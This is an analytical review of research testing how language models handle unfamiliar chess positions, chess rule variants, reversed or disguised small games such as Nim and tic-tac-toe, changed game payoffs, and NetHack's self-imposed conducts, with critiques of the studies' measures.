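The researchers used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, as a reference player. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position. Good play was therefore possible in all three kinds, but the range of Leela's results suggests that some were harder than others.

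Claude's result for unfamiliar positions is partly due to a limit on answer length. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and 200 of its 500 answers hit the limit because Claude began reasoning in text instead of giving the move in the required format. Excluding those answers lowers its share of illegal moves from 72% to 54%.

### What extra reasoning buys

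Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, using about 3,400 tokens per position; by 85% in nearby ones, using about 11,800; and by 65% in unfamiliar ones, using about 17,000. The researchers calculated that the reduction per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% in familiar positions, 7.2% in nearby ones and 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. They conclude that reasoning in its current form mainly amplifies memorisation.

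This measure can't support that conclusion. A reduction cannot exceed 100%, so the gain per token must be small when a model uses many tokens. Even if GPT-5 had found the best move in every nearby position, its gain would have been only 8.5% per 1,000 tokens, far below the figure for familiar positions.

Reasoning shrank the gap in loss between familiar and unfamiliar positions from about 795 centipawns to 287. The study reports that the gap widened because it compares the two losses as a ratio, which rose from 16 to 25. The ratio grew because play in familiar positions became nearly perfect.

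The claim that progress is slowing has a similar weakness, because progress looks slow only if the comparison leaves out GPT-5's reasoning. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions but only 6% in unfamiliar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss in unfamiliar positions was 66% lower than GPT-4o's.

### Illegal moves and the limits of the study

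The researchers consider the illegal moves their best evidence. A strong move may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should become slower but no less accurate. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which participants looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. Participants took longer but still made errors less than 1% of the time.

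However, placing the pieces at random often left the side to move in *check*, meaning that its king was under attack. This happened in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 3.4% of the nearby ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the attack immediately, which makes most other moves illegal. In the unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves almost only when it was in check (21.9% of positions with a check, compared with 0.9% of those without). Even without a check, every model made illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions than in nearby ones, though the gap was smaller.

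The researchers note that the three kinds of position also differ in their pieces, pawn structure and number of legal moves, so the study does not show that unfamiliarity alone causes the decline. They have no human results for the same positions, so they can't rule out that people would also choose weaker moves. Random positions mostly test short-term calculation, so the results do not cover long-term planning. The researchers leave open whether the results apply outside chess. They also did not test other ways of describing the board, and an unusual position produces an unusual line of text, which may itself be harder for a model to read.

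### Changing the position or changing the rules

In an unfamiliar position, an agent has little to recall, but its knowledge of chess still applies. Changing a rule makes some of that knowledge false while the board still looks familiar, so it tests whether the agent can set old habits aside. Changing the objective tests the same ability.

Unfamiliar positions are easier to use than changed rules because they need no new instructions that an agent could misunderstand, and an ordinary engine can grade the moves. A changed rule requires a comprehension check and an engine that supports the new rule. It must also change which moves are good, which is hard to judge in advance. For some small games, a computer can work out the best play exactly, even with the goal reversed, but chess is far too large for that.

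*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) uses AlphaZero to estimate the effect of rule changes in chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that starts with only the rules of a game and learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The researchers trained a new AlphaZero for ordinary chess and another for each of nine rule changes. Each version played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied the games and described how the style of play had changed.

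Three of the changes ban existing moves. Two restrict castling, a special move that a player can make once per game to bring the king to safety, and the third stops pawns from advancing two squares on their first move. A fourth change counts *stalemate*, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, as a win for the other player instead of a draw. The remaining five changes add new moves.

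To compare openings, the researchers sampled opening lines from one version's network and calculated how likely the other version's network was to play them:

D = average of [log p(line) − log q(line)]

Here p is the probability of a line in the game it came from and q is its probability in the other game. A D of 2.5 means a line is typically about 12 times less likely in the other game, and a D of 24.2 means about 33 billion times less likely. A line that is illegal in the other game would make D infinite, so the lines come from the variant for bans and from ordinary chess for added moves. The figures for bans and added moves are therefore only roughly comparable.

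The researchers also estimated each piece's value by fitting a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece, with the pawn's value set to 1.

| Rule | Difference in openings (D) | White's score at 1 second and 1 minute per move | Value of knight, bishop, rook, queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 51.8%, 50.8% | 3.05, 3.33, 5.63, 9.5 |
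| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.5 | 53.0%, 51.1% | 2.95, 3.13, 4.76, 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 5.2 | 52.6%, 50.8% | 3.10, 3.22, 5.34, 9.42 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 7.2 | 51.0%, 50.4% | 3.14, 3.40, 5.37, 9.85 |
| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 10.4 | 53.6%, 50.9% | 2.72, 2.95, 4.69, 8.3 |
| Pawns may step back | 11.7 | 51.1%, 50.1% | 2.65, 2.85, 4.67, 9.39 |
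| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 11.9 | 56.8%, 54.0% | 2.25, 2.46, 3.58, 7.12 |
| No castling | 13.2 | 53.3%, 51.3% | 2.97, 3.13, 5.02, 9.49 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 20.3 | 51.6%, 50.3% | 2.95, 3.14, 5.36, 9.62 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 24.2 | 52.8%, 50.5% | 1.8, 1.98, 2.99, 5.92 |

Letting pawns move sideways changed the game most. In ordinary chess, a badly placed pawn can be a permanent weakness, but under this rule players could keep rearranging their pawns, and 11.4% of all moves were sideways pawn moves. Pawns became so useful that a knight or bishop was worth only about two of them. The game became faster and more tactical when pawns could move two squares from anywhere, and slower and more strategic when they could never do so.

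Four of the variants had lower draw rates than ordinary chess at both speeds: the two with extra two-square pawn moves, the one without castling, and the one where stalemate counts as a win. Draws were most common when pawns could step back or could never move two squares. In every variant, longer thinking time produced more draws.

### Does it matter if stalemate is a win?

Counting stalemate as a win instead of a draw changed the openings less than any other variant did, and some of that small difference may come from chance variation in training. White's score at one minute per move rose by only 0.3 percentage points, which is within chance for 1,000 games. The rule completely changes some simple endings, however. For example, some positions with a king and pawn against a lone king are draws under normal rules only because of stalemate.

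Kramnik had expected many more decisive games and was surprised to find about as many as in ordinary chess. The defending side could usually avoid the endings in which the new rule mattered. Although the variant was among the four with the fewest draws, he judged the overall effect minor.

In this variant, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, but that figure overstates the new rule's effect. AlphaZero had no reason to prefer checkmate, and it often chose stalemate when it could have had either.

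Banning castling changed the openings far more, even though each player can castle only once per game. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly favoured the Berlin Defence, an opening in which White's main reply is to castle early. Without castling, that line is impossible, and both kings stay exposed for longer. When the ban lasted only ten moves, AlphaZero mostly played slowly and castled once it ended.

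An agent could therefore play the stalemate variant well by relying almost entirely on memorised play, at least from the normal starting position. A better test of that rule would start from endings in which it decides the result. Self-play can reveal this kind of problem before anyone tests a language model. However, D measures how much the openings differ, not how much worse the old strategy does under the new rule. To measure that, a tester could have the AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess play the variant against the AlphaZero trained on the variant. Tomašev and colleagues had each version play only against itself.

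### How well language models play ordinary chess

A lower score on a chess variant means little unless the model plays ordinary chess reasonably well. Many models did not meet this standard in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Only reasoning models scored above 50%, even though every model could ask for a list of legal moves. Non-reasoning models won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% because they failed to give a valid instruction or move.

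The researchers then had the better models play an engine with adjustable strength. The best of those tested, OpenAI's o3 with low reasoning effort, reached an Elo rating of about 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com, only slightly above the site's average. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison of 11 models, chosen in February 2026, with every pair playing 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost if they failed to give a legal move in four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1,325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297, o3 with 1,009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The researchers set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so these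 ratings are not on the scale used for human players. Given the gap between their ratings, Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to score about 90% against GPT-5.2.

Judging by o3, which appears in both studies, Gemini 3 Pro would probably rate above 1,000 on the chess.com scale. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different harnesses and settings. Models released later in 2026 may well be stronger.

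The best models now follow the rules reliably in ordinary games. The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings. Failing to respond to a check was a common error here, as in the randomly generated positions.

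Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also started games from 20 popular openings, because the models had all favoured the same one, the Sicilian Defence. The ranking barely changed, so it did not depend on that one opening. But popular openings are well documented, so this result does not show how the models would cope with unfamiliar ones. Only the models near the top of this ranking are suitable for a test of chess variants. A model that already needs several retries per game would probably do badly under any rules, so its score would have little room to fall.

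## Small games whose best play is known

Even with thousands of self-play games, AlphaZero could only roughly estimate how much a rule change matters in chess. In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the effect exactly by working backwards from the finished positions, whose results the rules give. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. A game is *solved* once someone has worked out the result of best play, either in this way or by a mathematical proof.

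A designer can study the effect of a changed objective by solving the game once for each goal and comparing the best moves. The designer can also play the old strategy under the new goal to find exactly how much worse it does than the best strategy. Nim and tic-tac-toe show how much the effect of reversing the goal can vary between games.

### Reversing the goal of Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps. In the normal game, whoever takes the last object wins.

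The best strategy depends on the *nim-sum*. To find it, split each heap into powers of two, so that 5 becomes 4 + 1 and 7 becomes 4 + 2 + 1. Then count how many heaps contain a 4, a 2 and a 1. The nim-sum is zero if all these counts are even. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

| Heap | Contains a 4 | Contains a 2 | Contains a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | yes |
| 3 | | yes | yes |
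| 5 | yes | | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Count | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three counts are even, so the nim-sum is zero, and the player to move will lose against correct play. Any move changes only one heap, which makes at least one count odd. The opponent can always make the counts even again by finding the largest power of two with an odd count and shrinking a heap that contains it. An empty table also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last object. The second player can therefore always win from 1, 3, 5, 7. For example, if the first player removes the heap of 7, the second player cuts the 5 to 2, which leaves 1, 3, 2 and a nim-sum of zero.

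Reversing the objective, so that taking the last object loses, does not change correct play until only one heap has more than one object. The player to move at that point can win either game by reducing that heap to one object or none. The player should leave an even number of single objects in the normal game and an odd number in the reversed game. From 1, 1, 4, the right move in the normal game is to take all four objects from the large heap, leaving two singles. In the reversed game it is to take three, leaving three singles. The players cannot pass, so they then take one each in turn, and the opponent gets the last.

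Earlier moves are the same because a position with exactly one large heap never has a nim-sum of zero, since no other heap contains that heap's largest power of two. A player who keeps restoring the nim-sum to zero therefore never gives the opponent this deciding position, and the opponent eventually has to create it.

A game that starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 384 positions (2 × 4 × 6 × 8, since each heap can have any size from zero to its starting size). In 272 of them, the same moves are right in both games. In 96, the one winning move in the normal game loses the reversed game. The other 16 have no heap larger than 1, so the choice of move doesn't affect who wins.

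A second player who follows the normal rule from 1, 3, 5, 7 meets only one of those 96 positions per game, but would lose every reversed game, even against an opponent who moves at random. Someone who plays normal Nim perfectly from a winning position always takes the last object, which loses the reversed game. The number of moves that a new goal changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects results.

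### Reversing the goal of tic-tac-toe

In reversed tic-tac-toe, the first player to complete a line of three loses. The player who starts can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then answering each of the opponent's moves by taking the square directly opposite. That square is always free, because the eight outer squares form four opposite pairs and each exchange fills one pair.

The proof covers two kinds of line. Four lines run through the centre, and each consists of the centre and two opposite squares. The starting player never holds both squares of an opposite pair, so they can't complete any of these lines. The other four lines are the sides of the board. The starting player takes a square on one side only after the opponent has taken the opposite square, so they could complete the top row, for example, only after the opponent had completed the bottom row and lost.

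Both versions of tic-tac-toe end in a draw with best play, but they require different moves. Suppose X starts in the centre, O takes the top-left corner, X takes the bottom-right corner and O takes the top-middle square. In the normal game, X can then win by taking the top-right corner, which blocks the top row and threatens two lines at once.

In the reversed game, the same move loses because the starting player must now avoid the two squares that would complete those lines. The opponent takes middle-left, the starting player takes bottom-middle, the only safe square left, and the opponent takes middle-right. The starting player must then take bottom-left, which completes a diagonal. The correct move was the opposite square, bottom-middle, which in the normal game would have let the opponent complete the top row immediately.

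In reversed tic-tac-toe, an agent that habitually blocks its opponent's lines and builds its own goes wrong by the fifth move. In reversed Nim, an agent with an equally strong habit of playing the ordinary strategy chooses the right moves until near the end. A tester who scores individual moves would therefore see a much larger drop in tic-tac-toe, although the ordinary strategy can lose either game.

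### Familiar games in disguise

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026), which disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game, also disguised Nim. It tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and developers of open models. Each model played 100 games of each form against a program that plays perfectly, and went first in half of them.

The study used four disguises for tic-tac-toe. The mildest drops the name of the game and replaces X and O with B and W. In the magic-square form, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

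| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

A third form adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. The last is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, where each jump length can be claimed only once.

The researchers measured how often a model chose one of the best moves, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. The table shows the percentage of moves that were among the best and, in brackets, the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

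| Model | Standard | No name | Magic square | Magic square plus 5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94) | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36) | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
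| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42) | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

The researchers conclude that the disguises left performance largely unchanged. Most of the table supports this, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 each lost more than 20 percentage points in the river story. No model did worse in the magic-square form than in the standard game, and seven did better. The researchers suggest that the models already knew the magic square as a mathematical puzzle. It may also be easier to check whether three numbers add up to 15 than to find lines on a board described in text.

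A model's score can also stay stable while it produces many more tokens per move. GPT-5.4 produced about 800 tokens per move in the standard game and 3,600 in the river story. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's count rose from about 2,200 to 8,800.

Stable scores also do not rule out memorised play when a model has recognised the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of summaries for every disguise, so its perfect scores could come from recall, reasoning or both. These counts are minimums for recognition, since a model may recognise a game without mentioning it.

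The researchers' best evidence against recall is the form with 5 added, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of summaries but still chose a best move 99.1% of the time. It probably worked out many of those moves from the rules. In the river story, it named the game in 19% of summaries and played much worse. That small drop in recognition can't explain the much worse play, and the long story may have been harder to follow.

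GPT-OSS 120B's results in the standard game may be a sign of recall. It drew 80 games against the perfect program but only 68 against a weaker one that sometimes made mistakes. Most of the difference came from invalid answers, which rose from 8 to 23. The researchers suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions that are rarer in training data, like the unfamiliar chess positions that produced many illegal moves.

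### Nim with the goal already reversed

The study's Nim starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 objects, and the player who takes the last object loses, so the goal is reversed even in the undisguised version. Each model played 100 games against the perfect program and could win only the 50 in which it moved second. GPT-5 nano won 44 of these, GPT-OSS 120B won 47, GPT-5 mini won 49, and the other six models won all 50.

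A player who followed the normal rule perfectly would have won none of these games, so none of the nine models was using that rule throughout. Such a player would still have scored roughly two-thirds on the study's per-move measure, because each winnable game has about three decisions that count (a number implied by the width of the confidence intervals) and only the last would be wrong. This is a good reason to report wins as well as individual moves.

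However, the result doesn't show that the models adapted to a new goal. The reversed game is at least as familiar as the normal one, and its strategy appears in the same books and articles. The researchers also didn't test normal Nim, so there is no baseline.

The three disguises made little difference to how well the models played. In one, players dim light bulbs instead of removing objects, and in another they help four characters escape across a grid. In the hardest form, players add objects until each heap reaches a target size, and whoever completes the last heap loses. There, GPT-OSS 120B's share of best moves fell from 98.0% to 91.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 100% to 95.4%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only 76% and 71% of summaries but chose a best move at least 99% of the time. The other seven models named it in at least 89%.

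The smaller models played Nim better than tic-tac-toe. The researchers attributed this to the nim-sum, a short calculation that works in almost every position, whereas tic-tac-toe requires a player to track threats across a board. A complete plan for Nim is therefore easy to memorise.

A stronger test would combine a disguise with a reversed goal. For instance, the magic-square game could be changed so that the first player to hold three numbers adding up to 15 loses. Numbers in opposite squares of the grid add up to 10, so the starting player can avoid losing by taking 5 and then answering each number *n* with 10 − *n*. A model that recognised tic-tac-toe and recalled its usual strategy would choose badly, and the new strategy is simple enough to work out. The study did not include such a game.

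### New payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Changing the points a game awards can also change its goal. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the points in two common textbook games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, with the two newer Claude models run with and without extended reasoning. All of these models are old as of late 2026.

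In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The instructions gave the points for each outcome without naming the game.

| Outcome of a round | Original points | Changed points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 6 each |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 6 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator | 4 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator |
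| Both defect | 2 each | 2 each |

With the original points, defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does. The changed points turn the game into a *Stag Hunt*, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. A player now earns more by making the same choice as the other player. If *q* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 1 + 5*q* on average and defecting earns 2 + 2*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above one third.

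The researchers also made a version that renamed the actions "stag" and "hare" but kept the original points, and another that changed both the names and the points. Each game lasted 16 rounds. Models played copies of themselves and several simple programs under various prompts, usually five times per pairing. Besides points, the researchers recorded how often each model cooperated, how many tokens it used, how often it gave invalid answers, and how soon it "comprehended" its opponent.

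That last measure does not capture comprehension well. It is the first round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. A player that always defects never earns less than its opponent under either set of points, so it would get the best possible value, round 1, while ignoring the opponent's moves.

The points scored are more useful. The next table gives average totals with the simplest prompt, before and after the point values changed. The alternating program switches between defecting and cooperating whatever the model does. The adaptive program plays the best reply to the model's most frequent move so far. The last two rows give calculated totals for a player who always defects and for one who plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

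| Player | Against a copy of itself | Against the alternating program | Against the adaptive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64 → 96 | 54 → 51 | 30 → 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64 → 96 | 55 → 52 | 30 → 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended reasoning | 64 → 96 | 53 → 50 | 31 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 → 84 | 56 → 52 | 33 → 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning | 32 → 68 | 63 → 49 | 35 → 57 |
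| DeepSeek R1 | 37 → 44 | 63 → 48 | 33 → 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 → 96 | 52 → 51 | 32 → 82 |
| Mistral Large | 61 → 66 | 54 → 44 | 26 → 89 |
| Always defect | 32 → 32 | 64 → 48 | about 32 → about 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 64 → 96 | about 55 → about 41 | about 32 → 89 or 96 |

The scores of 96 can't show whether the strongest models responded to the new incentives, though Georgousis and colleagues take them as evidence that they did. Those models had already cooperated with their copies in every round of the original game, which earned them 4 × 16 = 64 points. The same strategy earns 6 × 16 = 96 points in the changed game.

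The large gains against the adaptive program have a similar weakness. Tit-for-tat would earn 96 points if the program cooperated in the first round, and 1 + 4 + 14 × 6 = 89 if it defected. Over five games, tit-for-tat would average 91.8 if the program opened by cooperating in two of them and 93.2 if it did so in three. These are exactly the averages for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, so the models could have produced them by playing a memorised strategy without using the points. Tit-for-tat does not explain their results against the alternating program, where both models earned about ten points more than it would have.

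Play against the alternating program is the best test of the three, because the program's moves are the same whatever the model does. In the original game, always defecting earns 64 points, the maximum. With the changed points, always defecting earns 48, always cooperating earns 56, and matching the program's moves earns 64. DeepSeek R1 averaged 62.6 in the original game and 47.8 in the changed one, where it evidently kept the old strategy, since it cooperated in only about a tenth of rounds.

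The new points may not explain all of that failure, because matching the program also requires a player to notice its pattern, which was unnecessary in the original game. No model came close to 64 with this prompt. Still, always cooperating would have been an easy way to score higher. DeepSeek R1's low scores against its own copy are weaker evidence, because defecting is the right choice for a player who expects the other to defect.

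Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning gives the clearest sign of adaptation. It defected throughout the original game against a copy of itself, earning 32 points, then averaged 68 when the points were changed. Results varied widely across only five games, but it could not have reached that average by continuing to defect.

### What happened when only the names changed

Georgousis and colleagues almost certainly swapped two sets of results. In their tables for the version with new names and the original points, many models that cooperate in every round against copies of themselves earn 96 points each, but the original points would give them 64. The tables for the version with new names and new points show 64 instead of the expected 96.

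If the two sets are swapped back, renaming the actions alone had little effect on most models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still earned 64 points against its copy and about 30 against a program that always defects, but Mistral Large's score against its copy fell from 61 to 53. The researchers write that renaming the actions made models much more cooperative towards the programs, but that effect occurred in the version that also changed the points.

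### Why a bigger prize can make a move rarer

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a change in scoring can be hard to guess. Normally a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit, so the best strategy is to choose at random, giving each move a probability of 1/3. When both players do this, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

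Suppose that winning with rock now earns 3 points and costs the loser 3, while the other wins stay at 1. Let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The average points from each move are:

- rock: 3*s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − 3*r*

In equilibrium, the three expected payoffs must be equal, or a player could gain by choosing the move with the highest payoff more often. They must also equal zero, since one player's gain is the other's loss and both play the same way. Setting them to zero gives *p* = 3*s* and *r* = *s*, so the probabilities are 1/5 for rock, 3/5 for paper and 1/5 for scissors.

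The bigger prize for rock therefore makes rock rarer. If players chose rock more often, their opponents would gain by playing paper. Scissors also becomes rarer because it now loses 3 points to rock. If the prize were bigger but scissors still lost only 1 point to rock, the equilibrium would be 1/3 rock, 7/15 paper and 1/5 scissors, and rock would be as common as before.

Georgousis and colleagues tripled the payoff for a different result, paper against rock. The same calculation gives 1/5 rock, 1/5 paper and 3/5 scissors. Paper becomes less common even though it wins the larger prize, and scissors becomes more common even though its own payoffs are unchanged. The researchers write that a shift towards "higher-reward actions" would show that a model had adapted, but a model that simply played more paper would be easy to beat with scissors.

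The researchers report that many models kept choosing the three moves about equally often, which suggests they were reusing the familiar strategy. In a 24-round game, these models would play scissors about eight times, compared with about 14 times at the new equilibrium. An opponent who noticed could play paper every time and gain an average of 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points per game.

The paper also reports that these models scored close to zero, but this is little evidence of how well they adapted. Every strategy averages zero against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, and two copies of the same model average zero between them however badly they play. In this game, adaptation has to be measured by how often a model plays each move, or by how it scores against opponents with exploitable habits.

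Another version reversed which moves win, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Choosing each move with equal probability is still best against a strong opponent, but against a program that repeats a pattern, the familiar answer to each move now loses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 remained fairly stable, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became less consistent. The researchers found that changing the points made the game harder for models than changing the names did, and that changing both made it harder still.

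### From small games to long ones

These games are easy to solve because they are small, but their size also limits what they can show about generalisation. A model can work through many of the possible continuations of a tic-tac-toe position in a single answer, so it may adapt to a new goal by brute calculation. In a game of thousands of moves, it has to choose a plan long before it can calculate the result, keep track of the new goal throughout, and recover from earlier mistakes.

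In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 made few or no mistakes in tic-tac-toe and Nim. In Connect Four, a somewhat larger game where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, each model won all ten of its games against random play but lost all ten against a strong but imperfect search program. The models lost after an average of about ten moves of their own, while a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players. Near-perfect play in the smallest games did not carry over even to another simple board game with its usual goal, although ten games per model against each opponent is a small sample and stronger models have appeared since.

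Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, similarly argue that results from fixed, well-known games in general do not allow confident predictions about more varied and messy settings. They generate new games with a program instead.

In long games, it is also harder to establish how much worse an agent does by keeping its old strategy when the objective changes. Nobody can list the best moves in NetHack or Minecraft under two different goals and compare them, so a designer has to estimate the difference from how well reference players do. An agent may also follow the old plan for hours before it becomes clear that the plan no longer leads to a win.

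## Forbidden-action runs in NetHack and Pokémon

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game displayed in text characters. To win, which the game calls *ascending*, the player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from a dungeon more than 50 levels deep and carry it back up. Every game generates a new dungeon, the player sees only what the character has explored, and death is permanent. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that players won about 0.96% of the games on a popular public server in January 2024.

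NetHackWiki's *Conduct* traces the idea of having the game track players' restrictions, or conducts, to October 1997, when David E. Smith suggested in a newsgroup that players might choose an "ethos", such as vegetarianism or atheism, and earn a bonus for winning without breaking it. The developers added tracking in version 3.3.0. A new character starts with nine conducts: no food, no religion, no hitting with a wielded weapon, no killing, no reading or writing, no genocide (wiping out a species by magic), no transforming objects, no changing form and no wishes. The player can view the list at any time, and breaking a conduct removes it.

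### Three bans and what players do instead

A *foodless* character may drink but may not eat anything, even in less obvious ways, including digesting a monster while in the form of another monster. According to NetHackWiki, characters start with 900 points of nutrition and normally lose one per turn, so the ban has no effect at first. After that, an ordinary player eats rations and fresh corpses. A foodless player prays when weak from hunger, which works if the last prayer was long enough ago, or wears a ring that slows digestion. Magic that turns the character into a new member of its own race also resets hunger.

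An old mailing-list post, *Downright fun*, argues that with these substitutes, the main problem for a foodless character is losing the other benefits of corpses, not starvation. Corpses are the main source of permanent powers such as poison resistance, which the character has to find elsewhere or do without.

Some players found the foodless conduct too easy and combined it with others. The atheist conduct, for example, bans prayer, the most reliable substitute for eating, so the two together can be much harder than either alone. The official ban on changing form has a loophole, because becoming a new member of one's own race does not count as a change. Fandom lists a stricter variant, "true polyselfless", that forbids using this loophole to relieve hunger.

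The *weaponless* conduct forbids hitting a monster with a wielded weapon. This takes away the main attack of a Valkyrie, a warrior who normally fights with a sword. She can still throw daggers, shoot arrows, use wands and spells, or fight with her bare hands. A Monk already fights best with bare hands and can play almost as usual. How much the ban disrupts the old strategy therefore depends on the character, and a tester who let an agent choose its own could measure very little.

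*Pacifists* may not kill monsters themselves, which changes the game more than any other restriction. They give up the usual way to gain experience levels and the useful items that monsters often leave when the player kills them, and they rely on pets to fight.

NetHackWiki describes a full plan for a gnomish Healer, who starts with plenty of gold and healing magic. The player first goes to a town in the Gnomish Mines, where most monsters are peaceful towards gnomes, and buys protection from a priest. The priest charges according to experience level, so protection is cheaper at a low level, but even at level 1 the full nine points can cost up to 3,200 gold. If short of gold, the player can drop some in a shop for credit and let the pet steal it back. Two paid consultations with the Oracle then raise a level 1 character to level 3 without a fight.

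Later the player needs a much stronger pet, ideally an Archon, a powerful angel that the player can get with a wish. The hardest opponent is the Wizard of Yendor, who starts at level 30 and returns one level higher each time he dies. Without further magic, a pet won't attack a monster more than one level above its own, and an Archon reaches only level 28 unaided. The player therefore has to save level-raising potions for the pet, whereas an ordinary player would probably drink them.

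Even walking is risky for a pacifist in NetHack, because moving into a monster's square attacks it, and one blow can kill a gecko. To avoid killing by accident, a player can wield a cream pie, which does no damage.

### What counts as killing

"Kill nothing" sounds like a simple instruction, but players have had to work out what it covers. These are some of the rulings on NetHackWiki:

| What happens | Is the pacifist conduct broken? |
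|---|---|
| The player's pet kills a monster | No |
| The player wipes out an entire species with genocide magic | No |
| A monster drowns in a pool that a fountain created | No |
| A levitating player swaps places with a pet, which lands in water and drowns | Yes |
| The player swaps places with a pet, which lands on a trap and dies | Only if the player knew about the trap |
| The player whistles for a pet, which lands on a trap and dies | No |
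| A monster dies in a pit that the player dug earlier | No |
| A monster dies in a pit that the player opens under it with a wand | Yes |
| A monster's own wand or breath attack reflects off the player and kills it | No |
| Medusa's own gaze reflects off the player and kills her | Yes |

These answers don't fit any everyday meaning of "kill". The two reflected attacks are the same kind of event, yet only one breaks the conduct. Players use the rule of thumb that a death counts if the character gains experience points for it, but this describes how the program works and gives little guidance on what a pacifist should want to avoid.

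An agent told only "do not kill any monster" could reasonably misjudge several of these cases. It might kill Medusa by reflecting her gaze and believe it had followed the rule. It might also decide that a pet's kills count as its own, and so avoid using pets to kill, the method most pacifist wins depend on. In either case, the result would depend more on the wording of the rule than on the agent's ability to adapt.

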